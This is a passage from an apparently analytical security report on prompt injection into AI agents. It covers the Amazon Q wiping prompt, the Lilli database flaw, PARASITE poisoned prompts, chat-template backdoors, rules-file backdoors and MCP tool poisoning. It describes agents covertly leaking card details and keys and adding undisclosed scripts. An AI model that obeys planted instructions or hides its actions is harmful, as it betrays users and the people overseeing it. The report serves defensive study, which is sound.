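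According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, the prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and said they had submitted a pull request in late June and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Zenity Labs found no June activity in the repository from the account that planted the prompt, but the attacker may have used a second account. AWS's explanation would explain how the attacker got the credentials without anyone handing them over.

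#### Which message role the text took

The hostile text probably never entered a system prompt, although press reports called this a prompt injection. The planted code started Amazon Q's command-line agent, a separate program, and passed it the text as an argument. It also set options that let the agent use any tool without asking permission and run without waiting for a person's reply.

*Update script for latest q cli releases*, by the GitHub user jsamuel1, reproduces the help text for that program, which defines the argument as "The first question to ask". Kiro's *CLI commands*, the documentation for another AWS coding agent with the same options, defines it the same way. A user would type the first question in a session, so the hostile text almost certainly arrived as a user message. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case's record from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems,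 also appears to class the step as direct injection.

This is an inference from documentation, since none of these sources shows the list of messages sent to the model. If it is right, the attack falls outside the definition of system prompt injection, because the attacker's code submitted the hostile text as the user's request. The real user made no competing request, so the text did not need the operator's authority. However, the attacker could have used the same access to the repository to alter any standing instructions that the extension supplied.

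#### What happened on users' machines

AWS says that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from executing. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says that the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Neither account reports any damage. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether the model would have followed the instructions. 404 Media judged the risk of wiped computers to be low.

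Version 1.84.0 was the latest release for about 31.5 hours, according to Zenity Labs' timestamps, before AWS replaced it with 1.85.0. Fortune (2025) reported that the compromised version had passed Amazon's verification and was public for two days. Installed copies still contained the code after the replacement, so AWS told customers to remove them. A prompt in a central database would have been slightly easier to repair, because restoring one row corrects the prompt for every user.

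An early version of AWS's security update said that no end users had been affected and credited outside security researchers with reporting the change. The public learned of the change on July 23, four days after the clean version came out, when 404 Media published its article. AWS published its bulletin later that day.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and added protection to CodeBuild against memory copying. It also advised customers not to automatically build pull requests from strangers. Wiz later reported another way to take over AWS repositories through CodeBuild. AWS (2026) said it had then changed credentials again, audited all its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Wiz's work concerned source code in general, but the flaw would also have exposed any prompt kept in those repositories.

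### Lilli: a claim of writable prompts

Lilli is an internal AI platform that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. In March 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, reported that its own AI agent had gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database. This was a researcher's demonstration that McKinsey hadn't commissioned, and CodeWall said it relied on the firm's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

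CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how its agent reached the platform's database. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a server accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two didn't require a login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. The application handled the search text safely as data, but it pasted the field names directly into the database command. An outsider could therefore use SQL injection, writing database commands where a field name belonged. The agent varied the request 15 times, using the error messages to work out the structure of the command, until it began to receive live data.

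CodeWall says that the same database held Lilli's system prompts and that one command in one web request could have rewritten them. It doesn't claim to have done so, and it says it limited its testing to verifying the flaws. There was thus no injected text and no effect on users.

Even the claim that the prompts were writable comes only from CodeWall. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a security writer accepts that the flaw was probably real but points out that CodeWall published no screenshots, sample requests or evidence of what the compromised account was allowed to do. The missing evidence about the account's permissions matters most here. A flaw in the step that saves searches lets an outsider rewrite prompts only if the database will run an additional command inserted through that step, and only if the application's account may change the table that holds the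 prompts. Both conditions are common, but being able to read data doesn't establish either of them.

According to the same commentary, McKinsey acknowledged the problems and said a forensic review found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. That statement doesn't address the prompts. According to its timeline, CodeWall found the flaw on February 28 and notified McKinsey on March 1. The next day, McKinsey closed the open endpoints, blocked the public documentation and took its development environment offline. CodeWall lists no change to where McKinsey keeps the prompts.

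Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, and a summary in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* have since described 95 writable system prompts in this case, which goes further than CodeWall's own report. CodeWall listed 95 "configs", a category that combines system prompts with model settings, among the things its agent found beyond the database. The report doesn't say how many were prompts or that all 95 were writable.

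### Whether this is just an ordinary break-in

Rai also presented Lilli as nothing new, calling the flaws "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system" (AppSec means application security). The commentary on CodeWall's report reaches a similar conclusion. On this view, someone who can rewrite a company's prompts can already do worse things, and the company does not need a separate theory of system prompt injection to know that it should fix the flaw that let them in.

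The objection fits outsiders better than insiders, since an xAI employee who changes Grok's prompt hasn't broken into anything. But companies have long dealt with staff who push unreviewed code, so the Grok edits alone don't prove that prompts pose a new problem. The difference is that an insider can edit a prompt without knowing how to program.

For intruders, the objection is right if the access they have already gained lets them do everything the agent can be prompted to do. Otherwise, control of the prompt adds the actions that the agent can take and that their existing access doesn't allow.

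| Case | What the access already allowed (W) | What control of the agent would add (P \ W) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Running code on the machine of anyone who installed the release | Almost nothing |
| Lilli, as CodeWall describes it | Reading and changing the production database | Slanting the answers that consultants receive, across the whole firm |
| The shop, with an intruder in the prompt panel | Editing the template | Sending refunds |

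The objection holds almost completely for Amazon Q, because code in an editor extension can normally delete a user's files by itself. Going through an agent gave the attack more ways to fail, since the agent had to be installed and the model had to comply. However, a request in plain English might get past a scanner that looks for destructive commands.

An intruder at McKinsey would already have had access to the stored conversations, which is a serious breach even if the prompts were left unchanged. CodeWall suggests that by rewriting the prompts, an attacker could also have subtly altered financial models and strategic advice, which consultants would have trusted because they came from their own firm's tool. Someone with write access could also mislead people by falsifying individual records, but a single change to the prompt would affect answers on every subject.

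The objection is weakest for the shop. Someone who has only a login to the prompt panel can't move money, but the agent can, and it takes its instructions from the panel. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone directs to use authority they don't have themselves. How much an intruder gains by changing the prompt depends on how the shop has divided its systems. If the intruder can edit the whole database and it includes the accounts that receive refunds, they can redirect the money by changing those entries, without using the agent.

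This argument about borrowed permissions is the best reply to the objection, but the reported cases do little to support it. Grok's altered prompt produced posts, and nobody rewrote Lilli's prompt. The Amazon Q attacker tried to use an agent's permissions but had comparable power without the agent. In none of these cases did an intruder use narrow access to a prompt to reach a more powerful tool.

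#### Whether companies guard prompts less strictly than code

CodeWall says that prompts rarely have access controls, version history or monitoring for unauthorised changes, but it cites no survey and has a commercial interest in the claim. In its account of Lilli, a flaw in a search feature exposed the firm's prompts but, as far as CodeWall reports, gave no one a way to change the program's code. This is consistent with the claim, as is the February edit to Grok, which one employee made without consulting anyone else.

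By May, xAI reviewed prompt changes the way software companies review code, but someone got around the review. At Amazon, the code itself had too little protection. These cases are too few and too mixed to show that prompts are generally less secure than code, but they do show that code review protects a prompt only as well as the company protects its code.

#### Whether anyone would notice

A company that suspects an intrusion can compare the programs on its servers with the versions it released. This detects altered code, but not an intrusion that changed only a row in a database. Databases can record every change, though, and configuration systems can keep old versions. The commentary on CodeWall's report is therefore right to call its claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" too absolute. xAI dated the May edit to within minutes, so it presumably had some record.

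A record is useful only once someone has a reason to look at it, and no operator in these cases credited its own monitoring with finding the problem. Users spotted both of the insiders' edits to Grok's prompt, the February one by reading the prompt and the May one by reading Grok's replies. Outside researchers reported the change to Amazon Q. McKinsey learned of Lilli's flaws from CodeWall, which says McKinsey's own scanners had missed them over more than two years of use.

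The edits that became public were ones that outsiders could catch. Grok's replies appear on a public network where thousands of people can compare them, and the Amazon Q prompt was in a public repository. An edit to the shop's prompt would be harder for outsiders to catch, because the prompt is private and each customer sees only one conversation.

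## Ready-made prompts and chat templates from third parties

An operator who installs a prompt written by a stranger can put an attacker's text into the system prompt without any break-in. Good prompts take time to write and test, so people share them. FlowGPT is a marketplace for prompts, and LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, runs a public hub from which a program can fetch a prompt by name. OpenAI's GPT store offers custom assistants that include their builders' instructions. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosts files that contain both a model and a chat template. Operators who use skill marketplaces place much the same trust in strangers.

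Installing a ready-made prompt or chat template gives its author the operator's place in the hierarchy. If the shop's owner copies a popular customer-service prompt into the template, every sentence of that prompt carries the operator's authority, including any the owner skimmed. The owner agreed only to run a customer-service prompt, so any hostile part hidden in it counts as system prompt injection. The attacker can do this without a password or an accomplice by writing a prompt that people want to use.

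### A prompt that fails on one question

Pham and Le developed PARASITE to build prompts that make a model misbehave only on one chosen question, and presented it at the language-processing conference ACL 2026. They assume an attacker who can query the target model but can't see its weights.

The attacker prepares two sets of questions. Q_t contains paraphrases of the target question, each with the wrong answer y′ that the attacker wants. Q_b contains ordinary, "benign" questions with their correct answers y. The search then looks for a system prompt p that makes this sum as small as possible:

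L(p) = average over Q_t of [−log Pr(y′ | p, x)] + average over Q_b of [−log Pr(y | p, x)].

Here Pr(y | p, x) is the probability that the model answers question x with y under the prompt p. An answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its average, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. A prompt gets a low total only if it misleads the model on the target and leaves it accurate elsewhere. The prompt must also read fluently and not resemble the target question, because the resemblance would reveal its purpose.

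In the first stage of the search, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole prompt. The program scores each draft by the share of benign questions the target model gets right, minus the share of paraphrases of the target question on which it fails to give the attacker's answer. A prompt that gets everything right, including the target question, scores 1 − 1 = 0. A prompt that produces the attacker's answer but gets every benign question wrong also scores 0. Only a prompt that produces the attacker's answer to the target question while keeping the benign answers correct gets close to 1. GPT-4o-mini then analyses the failures and writes a new draft. After three rounds, the best draft goes to the second stage.

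The second stage makes small changes to single words, because a rewriting model tends to remove the odd details that make the attack work. The program removes each word in turn to measure how much the loss changes. Starting with the most influential word, it tries splitting the word, swapping or deleting letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or substituting a synonym. It keeps the best change if the loss falls. Pham and Le estimate the cost at about $2 per target question, nearly all of it for the second stage's queries.

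The finished prompts contain no hostile instruction, so someone checking them for anything like the refund sentence would find nothing. One prompt led Qwen2.5-7B to name the wrong journalist as the first to report the My Lai massacre, yet it mentions neither Vietnam nor any massacre. It asks for exact answers to general-knowledge questions, but in strange wording. For example, an instruction to pay attention to details has become "salary exceptional attention to details". The search finds such wording by trial and error, but it doesn't show why the wording tips the model toward a wrong answer.

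### How well it worked on each model

Pham and Le optimized each prompt on 10 paraphrases of the target and 20 benign questions. They then tested it on 1,000 other benign questions and on new paraphrases of the target. The main text reports 100 new paraphrases per target, but one passage in the appendix reports only 10.

They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a rough measure. When asked where the American Live Aid concert took place, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered "John F. Kennedy Stadium" but scored 0 because the reference answer was "Philadelphia".

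In the first experiment, any wrong answer to the target question counted as a success for the attacker, so a low score on the target means the attack worked. The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Benign F1, hand-written prompt | Benign F1, PARASITE | Target F1, hand-written prompt | Target F1, PARASITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.09 | 63.84 | 54.00 | 33.36 |
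| Llama2-13B | 85.00 | 66.77 | 96.50 | 32.66 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.25 | 45.15 | 99.75 | 27.46 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.11 | 43.99 | 100.00 | 28.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.74 | 50.31 | 95.47 | 34.94 |
| Pythia-12B | 54.82 | 49.08 | 100.00 | 32.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.22 | 71.44 | 99.28 | 52.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.15 | 61.00 | 99.55 | 69.47 |

Pham and Le highlight a 30-point gap between benign and target scores on Llama2-7B. But the hand-written prompt already had a 19-point gap on that model, so the poisoning accounts for only about 11 of the 30 points. The starting target score of 54.00 is also puzzling, because they say they chose only target questions that each model answered correctly under a hand-written prompt. The attack succeeded more clearly on DeepSeek-7B, where the target score fell by 72 points and the benign score by 8.

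The claim of minimal side effects doesn't hold for every model. Llama2-13B lost 18 points on benign questions, about a fifth of its score, and Llama 3.1 lost 19. Anyone who compared such a prompt with an ordinary one would have reason to drop it. Pham and Le regard the loss as an unavoidable trade-off, because changing a model's answer on one subject also disturbs its answers on related ones. However, the benign test was general trivia, mostly unrelated to any particular target. A simpler explanation is that garbled instructions make small models worse at everything. Adding more benign questions to the search didn't recover the lost points.

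Among the commercial models, the attack worked better on GPT-4o-mini. Its target score fell by almost half under the poisoned prompt, while its benign score rose slightly, so a buyer who tested the prompt on ordinary questions would have seen no problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's target score fell by a smaller proportion, and its benign score dropped 8 points. These figures are rough because Pham and Le had the budget for only 10 target questions per commercial model.

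#### Making the model repeat a chosen falsehood

In the second experiment, the attack had to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions on subjects such as health and politics. The search used questions with two answer options, and the tests also included four-option and free-text versions. Here, a high target score means the attack succeeded.

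With two answer options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.03 for the attacker's answer under the poisoned prompt, compared with 41.52 under the hand-written one. DeepSeek-7B scored 58.92 under the poisoned prompt, and its benign score was 55.29. Both are not far above the score of about 50 that guessing would give.

Pham and Le argue from the free-text results that the prompt changes how the model reasons about the subject, not just which of two letters it chooses. The evidence is thin, because the attack raised Qwen2.5-7B's target score in free text by fewer than four points, from 58.55 under the hand-written prompt to 62.18 under the poisoned one.

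On the same free-text test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84.00 for the attacker's answer and GPT-4o-mini scored 52.50. With two options, they scored 84.44 and 45.00. Pham and Le give no hand-written baseline for these models, and TruthfulQA consists of falsehoods that models tend to repeat without any attack, so it isn't clear how much the poisoned prompts contributed to these scores.

### Why filters missed the poisoned prompts

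A marketplace could screen prompts by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. This works against attacks that produce near-gibberish. PARASITE changes individual words in fluent prose and has low perplexity as one of its conditions, so its prompts stand out less. Pham and Le also found misspellings such as "recieve" and "soley" in the prompts of commercial agents, so a filter strict enough to stop PARASITE would reject some of those prompts too.

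Other filters did no better. Pham and Le tried GPT-5 as a judge, GPT-5 as a grammar checker, and two content filters, Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Each flagged less than 7% of the PARASITE prompts, whereas GPT-5 flagged about 81% of prompts made with ECLIPSE, an older jailbreaking method. Content filters screen for harmful content, and a PARASITE prompt contains only advice on answering trivia.

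Pham and Le also had GPT-4o-mini correct the spelling and grammar of poisoned prompts before use. In the two-option test, DeepSeek-7B's target score fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. After a stronger rewrite, Qwen2.5-7B's was still 64.3, down from 73.0. Correcting finished prompts weakened the attack much less than taking typos out of the search, which made it collapse. In their examples, the correction repairs the spelling but leaves some of the wrong words, such as "interview" where the original had "question", and those words may carry part of the effect.

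This evidence against typo correction is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek-7B's score was near chance before the correction, so the correction had little effect to remove. The table that should give the full results mostly repeats the OpenAI models' figures under the names of DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the only evidence left is the numbers in the text and a chart.

A person might catch what the filters missed, since few people who read "salary exceptional attention" would paste it into their own product without wondering about it. Pham and Le did not study human readers, however. An attacker might do best with buyers who judge a prompt by its ratings and a few trial questions.

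### Would this work on newer models?

The models in these tests are old and small by the standards of 2026. Pham and Le compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the attack worked at every size. The larger versions kept more of their accuracy on benign questions, which helps the attacker. But Pham and Le tested only single questions, and none of the models had tools.

It is hard to predict how a current frontier model would respond to these attacks. PARASITE relies on odd wording that happens to confuse a model, and a stronger model may understand the intended meaning. Models have also become better at following instructions, which a plain hostile instruction depends on. Guo and Cai's results with GPT-5-mini suggest that a plain conditional instruction might work better than PARASITE's typos against a newer model, though it would be easier to spot.

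The nearest test on recent models involves third-party apps inside ChatGPT. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a hostile app can send text to the model. By default this text ranks below developer messages, but an undocumented parameter gives it the developer role. The researchers paired the hostile app with a harmless hotel finder and tested whether the hostile text could change the location that the model sent to the hotel finder. The attack worked on all six ChatGPT models available in May 2026, including GPT-5.5 Thinking, although GPT-5.2 Thinking required adapted wording. The main results show whether the attack succeeded on each model, but not how often. An app is a different route from a copied prompt, but the result suggests that third-party text is still a problem for recent models.

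### Custom assistants with hidden loyalties

With a custom assistant, the user doesn't copy the prompt and normally can't read it. In *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*, Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a public custom GPT called SmartShoes, presented as a neutral shoe adviser. Its hidden instructions told it to favour Xiangyu's Shoes, a fictional brand, and to keep those instructions secret. SmartShoes described itself as a helper for choosing shoes when asked what it could do. When a user asked it to compare Xiangyu's Shoes with Nike, it recommended Xiangyu's Shoes and produced a detailed table to justify the choice.

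Chang and colleagues claim that such an assistant would steer users to the brand whatever they asked for. Their demonstration doesn't test this claim, because the question they used named the brand. They also report only one conversation and give no success rate.

SmartShoes is a dishonest service rather than a case of system prompt injection, because its builder was also its operator. If the shop's owner chose SmartShoes to advise customers, they would have no prompt to inspect and would have to judge the assistant by its answers.

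### Prompts that come with settings

A shared prompt can also do harm through the settings packaged with it, even if the prompt's text is harmless. The Hacker News (2025) reported in June that the security company Noma had found such a flaw in LangSmith, LangChain's platform for developing and monitoring language-model applications. The flaw, nicknamed AgentSmith, scored 8.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

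Many entries in LangSmith's public hub were complete agents, and an author could configure one to use a proxy, a server that passes traffic between the agent and the model. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* explains that anyone who ran an agent with an attacker's proxy would send their messages, uploaded files and OpenAI key through the attacker's server. Security Magazine's *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (2025) reports that Noma also showed how the attacker could impersonate the model.

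Noma's finding concerned stolen data and false replies, and the attack didn't require hostile text in the prompt. But a server in that position receives the system prompt with each request and could rewrite it on the way to the model, leaving the operator's stored copy unchanged.

According to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, LangChain fixed the flaw within eight days by warning users who clone an agent that has a custom proxy. The company said the problem affected only people who chose to interact with malicious public prompts.

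The software library that programs use to fetch prompts from the hub had a related weakness. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, warns that the library could act on settings in a downloaded prompt instead of treating them as inert data, so a malicious prompt could again redirect the application's traffic. The advisory says prompts from within the same organisation are also risky, because an attacker with a leaked key or a colleague's account could publish a malicious version that the library loads without further warning. If the shop's software fetched its prompt this way every morning, a careful review at installation wouldn't protect it from a later change.

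### Chat templates that add instructions

An operator who wrote the whole system prompt may still be running someone else's instructions if the chat template has been altered. This risk applies to operators who download a model and run it themselves, because those who use a model through its maker's service get the maker's own template.

Many downloaded models come as GGUF files, which contain both the model's weights and its chat template. Model makers usually publish the full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into GGUF files that run on ordinary computers. An attacker can edit the template in one of these files and upload the result without access to the model's training or the victim's machines.

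A chat template is a program, usually written in a language called Jinja2, so it can contain conditions. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (July 2025) altered the template for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to insert a malicious script when the user asked for HTML, the code of web pages, but to leave requests for jokes or general information unchanged.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the general form of the attack. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ produces

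T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

When the trigger appears, the template inserts the instruction as system text, ahead of the operator's prompt. Otherwise the model receives the same text as it would from the clean template, so testing on inputs without the trigger cannot reveal the change. The added code is under ten lines long, in a template that may have hundreds.

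Fogel and colleagues distinguish their attack from system prompt injection, which in their usage requires control of the victim's deployment. But the hidden instruction still ends up with the operator's authority. The shop could compare its stored prompt with the approved copy every hour, which would catch an intruder's edit but miss this attack, because the template adds the attacker's text after the shop's software has handed over its messages.

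#### Tests on models and agents

The experiments covered 18 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In one, the trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy didn't change much when only the phrase or only the altered template was present. In another test, the models included the attacker's web address in their answers about 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when the template told them to hide it in a comment, and 67% when they had to encode it. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models.

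Fogel and colleagues report that models that followed instructions better were also easier to exploit, though they don't claim that one caused the other.

*BadTemplate*, another 2026 paper, uses the same mechanism. Its template adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt of models that sort text into categories.

Fogel and colleagues also tested agents with tools, which most research on poisoned prompts leaves out. One was browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, running on an altered copy of Qwen3-14B. The researchers asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. When card fields appeared at checkout, the template instructed the agent to send the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker's server. The agent did so in all four trials that reached checkout, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in the three trials that didn't reach checkout.

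The other was OpenHands, a coding agent. When a developer asked it to make a web application ready for production, it did the work but also added a script from the attacker's server, which it didn't mention in its explanation. The script would have harmed the application's later users, who had never dealt with the agent.

Larger tests gave more varied results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the attack success rate was 69% for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task or ran out of space, and the model did not refuse the hidden instruction. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate was 83% for Mistral-8B and 34% for GPT-OSS-20B, but GPT-OSS-20B also chose the attacker's tool in 17% of runs without the attack.

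The defences that come with these benchmarks barely helped, because they mark off or filter text from users and tools, and the hostile text didn't come from either. One defence, which adds instructions not to be diverted, did reduce Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

### Altered templates in circulation

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's security scans raised no warning. They look for malicious code, and an altered template uses only ordinary template commands. A template is readable text, so a careful operator can compare it with the one the model's maker published. But the comparison would also show the changes that many honest publishers make to their templates.

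Fogel found that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a collection. This made checking harder, because an attacker could put a clean file first and altered ones after it. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a popular program for running downloaded models, loads the template automatically. Its makers said that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

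There is little sign that attackers have adopted the method. In January 2026 Splunk, a data-analysis company, examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson reports that his team found nothing malicious, and he calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". The team had narrowed the collection to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site by April, so the team may have excluded some that it should have inspected.

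*Canary*, an apparently later audit in which an unnamed developer checked 185,000 models, lists 24 dangerous templates. Of these, 20 try to run code on the victim's computer and four change what the model writes. One of the four adds a hidden link to the conversation and tells the model not to reveal why, but that model has "test" in its name, which suggests an experiment. The audit claims zero false positives, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. Even if all four are real attacks, they affect about one model in 46,000.

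## Instruction files, skills and tool descriptions that agents load

An agent may load rules files from code repositories, tool descriptions from outside servers and skills from marketplaces, any of which can contain text written by strangers. This applies even to agents on a vendor's hosted model, where altered chat templates are no threat. All three exist to tell the agent how to behave, so an attacker who plants text in them does not have to disguise it as an instruction, as an attacker using email would.

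### Rules files in code repositories

A rules file is an instruction file that tells a coding assistant how to write code for a particular project, for example which libraries to use and how to name things. Cursor, a code editor built around an AI assistant, and GitHub Copilot, an assistant that runs inside VS Code, both use rules files. The file often comes from a stranger, since the developer may have cloned it with a repository or copied it from a public collection.

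The assistant reads the file when it works on the project, even if the developer never mentions it. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the rules "system-level instructions" but doesn't show which message they are sent in. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md under the user role, so the label may not fit every product. An assistant that follows the rules can run terminal commands with the same access to the computer as the editor, which may include the developer's passwords and keys.

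Developers who open a rules file may not see everything in it. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack that the security company Pillar named the Rules File Backdoor, which hides instructions in Unicode characters that people can't see but the model still receives. According to SC Media, the hidden text in Pillar's test told the assistant to add an outside script to web pages, claimed that company policy required this, and told the assistant not to mention it. When the researchers asked for an HTML page, both Copilot and Cursor added the script and left it out of their explanations. A developer could still have found the script by reading the generated code.

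Pillar reported the problem to Cursor in February 2025 and to GitHub in March. Cursor replied that its platform had no vulnerability and that the responsibility lay with users.

#### How often assistants obeyed

Pillar's test shows that the attack can work but not how often. Yue Liu's team measured that with 314 hostile instructions. (Yue Liu works at Singapore Management University. Fazhong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University led the study of OpenClaw skills described below.)

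The researchers started from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of commands that security teams use to check whether their monitoring detects attacks. They took each command's plain-English description, removed words such as "adversary", and put the result in a rules file under a heading that called it a mandatory first step for debugging. Most of the instructions described an action and left the assistant to work out the command. A script then opened the editor, asked the assistant to refactor the project according to the rules, and recorded every terminal command for up to three minutes.

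The main tests covered five projects in Cursor, which chose the model automatically. Success rates ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. On one of the projects the team also compared editors and models:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
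| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The software around the model seems to matter at least as much as the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed injected instructions more often than Claude 4 Sonnet in Cursor but less often in Copilot, and Gemini's rate differed by more than 30 points between the two editors. But the team ran each test only once, and both products have changed since mid-2025.

These rates depend on a setup that favored the attacker. The researchers configured both editors to run commands without asking for approval, and their scoring program counted an attack as successful even if the assistant ran only part of the intended command. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the program in 99.1% of cases, but they found that about a tenth of the successful attacks hadn't fully carried out the intended action.

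An approval prompt would have stopped some of these commands, but the attack can bypass it. In another 314 tests, the rules told the assistant to write the command into one of the project's source files, and the resulting file contained hostile code 88.2% of the time. A developer who later runs the program also runs the attacker's command, with no approval prompt from the assistant.

#### Which words made the difference

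Yue Liu and colleagues then varied the wording of 20 of the instructions. Fifteen worked with both the mandatory heading and the debugging excuse, 17 with the heading alone, none with the excuse alone, and one with neither. These results suggest that the assistant needs to be told to do the task first and that the reason given hardly matters, although the researchers conclude that attackers must frame their instructions carefully. Most lines in a rules file apply only when relevant, and an instruction to compress the home directory isn't relevant to refactoring unless something makes it so.

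The developer's request made little difference. The standard request mentioned the rules file, which might have made the hostile line part of what the user asked for. But 18 of the 20 attacks still worked when the request didn't mention the file, and 18 also worked when the developer only asked for the README to be rewritten, so the rules took effect without the user's endorsement.

### Descriptions sent by tool servers

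A tool server sends its tool descriptions when the agent connects to it. The client, the program that runs the agent, adds them to the model's context before the user asks for anything. Their position varies, but *MCPTox*, the benchmark described below, places them in the system prompt, next to the operator's text.

A tool description has no permissions, but the model reads it alongside the descriptions of every other tool it can use. If the shop's agent has a refund tool and a parcel-tracking tool from an outside company, the parcel company can put an instruction about refunds in its tool's description. If the agent followed the instruction, it would make the refund with the shop's own tool and credentials.

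Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among those affected. According to a summary by PolicyLayer, a vendor of security tools, the demonstration used a tool that supposedly added numbers. The user asked only for a sum, but the tool's description led the agent to leak two files from the user's computer: a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines, and Cursor's list of connected servers. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests client programs, includes the same kind of attack and uses a hidden parameter, a field in the tool call that the user isn't meant to notice.

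In a variant called tool shadowing, the hostile description changes how the agent uses a tool from a different, trusted server. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* lists this among the problems its researchers had found. The parcel company's sentence about refunds would be an example, and the owner would not find it by inspecting the refund tool.

In another variant, which security researchers call a rug pull, a server provides a harmless tool description until the user approves it, then replaces it with a hostile one. Willison drew attention to both variants in 2025 and linked them to the confused deputy problem.

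#### MCPTox: success rates across 20 model settings

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning with 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. For each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned tool to a system prompt that listed a server's genuine tools, gave the model an ordinary user request, and recorded which tool it tried to call. An attack succeeded only if the model used a genuine tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned tool's description, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

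The attacks used three designs. In the first, the poisoned tool offers a common function, such as giving the current time, but its description tells the agent to do something else first. In the second, the tool is presented as a background security check and adds a rule for other tasks, such as reading a private key before any file operation. In the third, the agent still uses the tool it chose, but the attack changes one detail of the call, such as an email's recipient.

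Changing a detail worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%, compared with 26.7% for the background check. The shop is vulnerable to this kind of attack because the attacker wants the agent to make the refund the customer asked for, with only the account number changed. An extra call to read a private key is out of place in a request to create a file, but a refund is expected in a conversation about refunds, so neither the model nor a person watching the list of tool calls has much reason to reject it.

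The average over all models and designs was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and GPT-4o-mini's was 61.8%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed only 14.9% of the time, just as it had resisted Guo and Cai's poisoned prompts better than newer models did. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. The Qwen3 family gives the cleanest test of this because its models can run with or without a stage of written reasoning:

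| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 points at every model size. Size showed no steady trend, since the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one. A model that reasons about the request may work through all the tool descriptions and apply an attacker's rule that it would have overlooked if it had answered at once.

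Refusals were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the hostile text weren't there. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it isn't stealthy, but it might still serve the purposes of an attacker who controls the tool.

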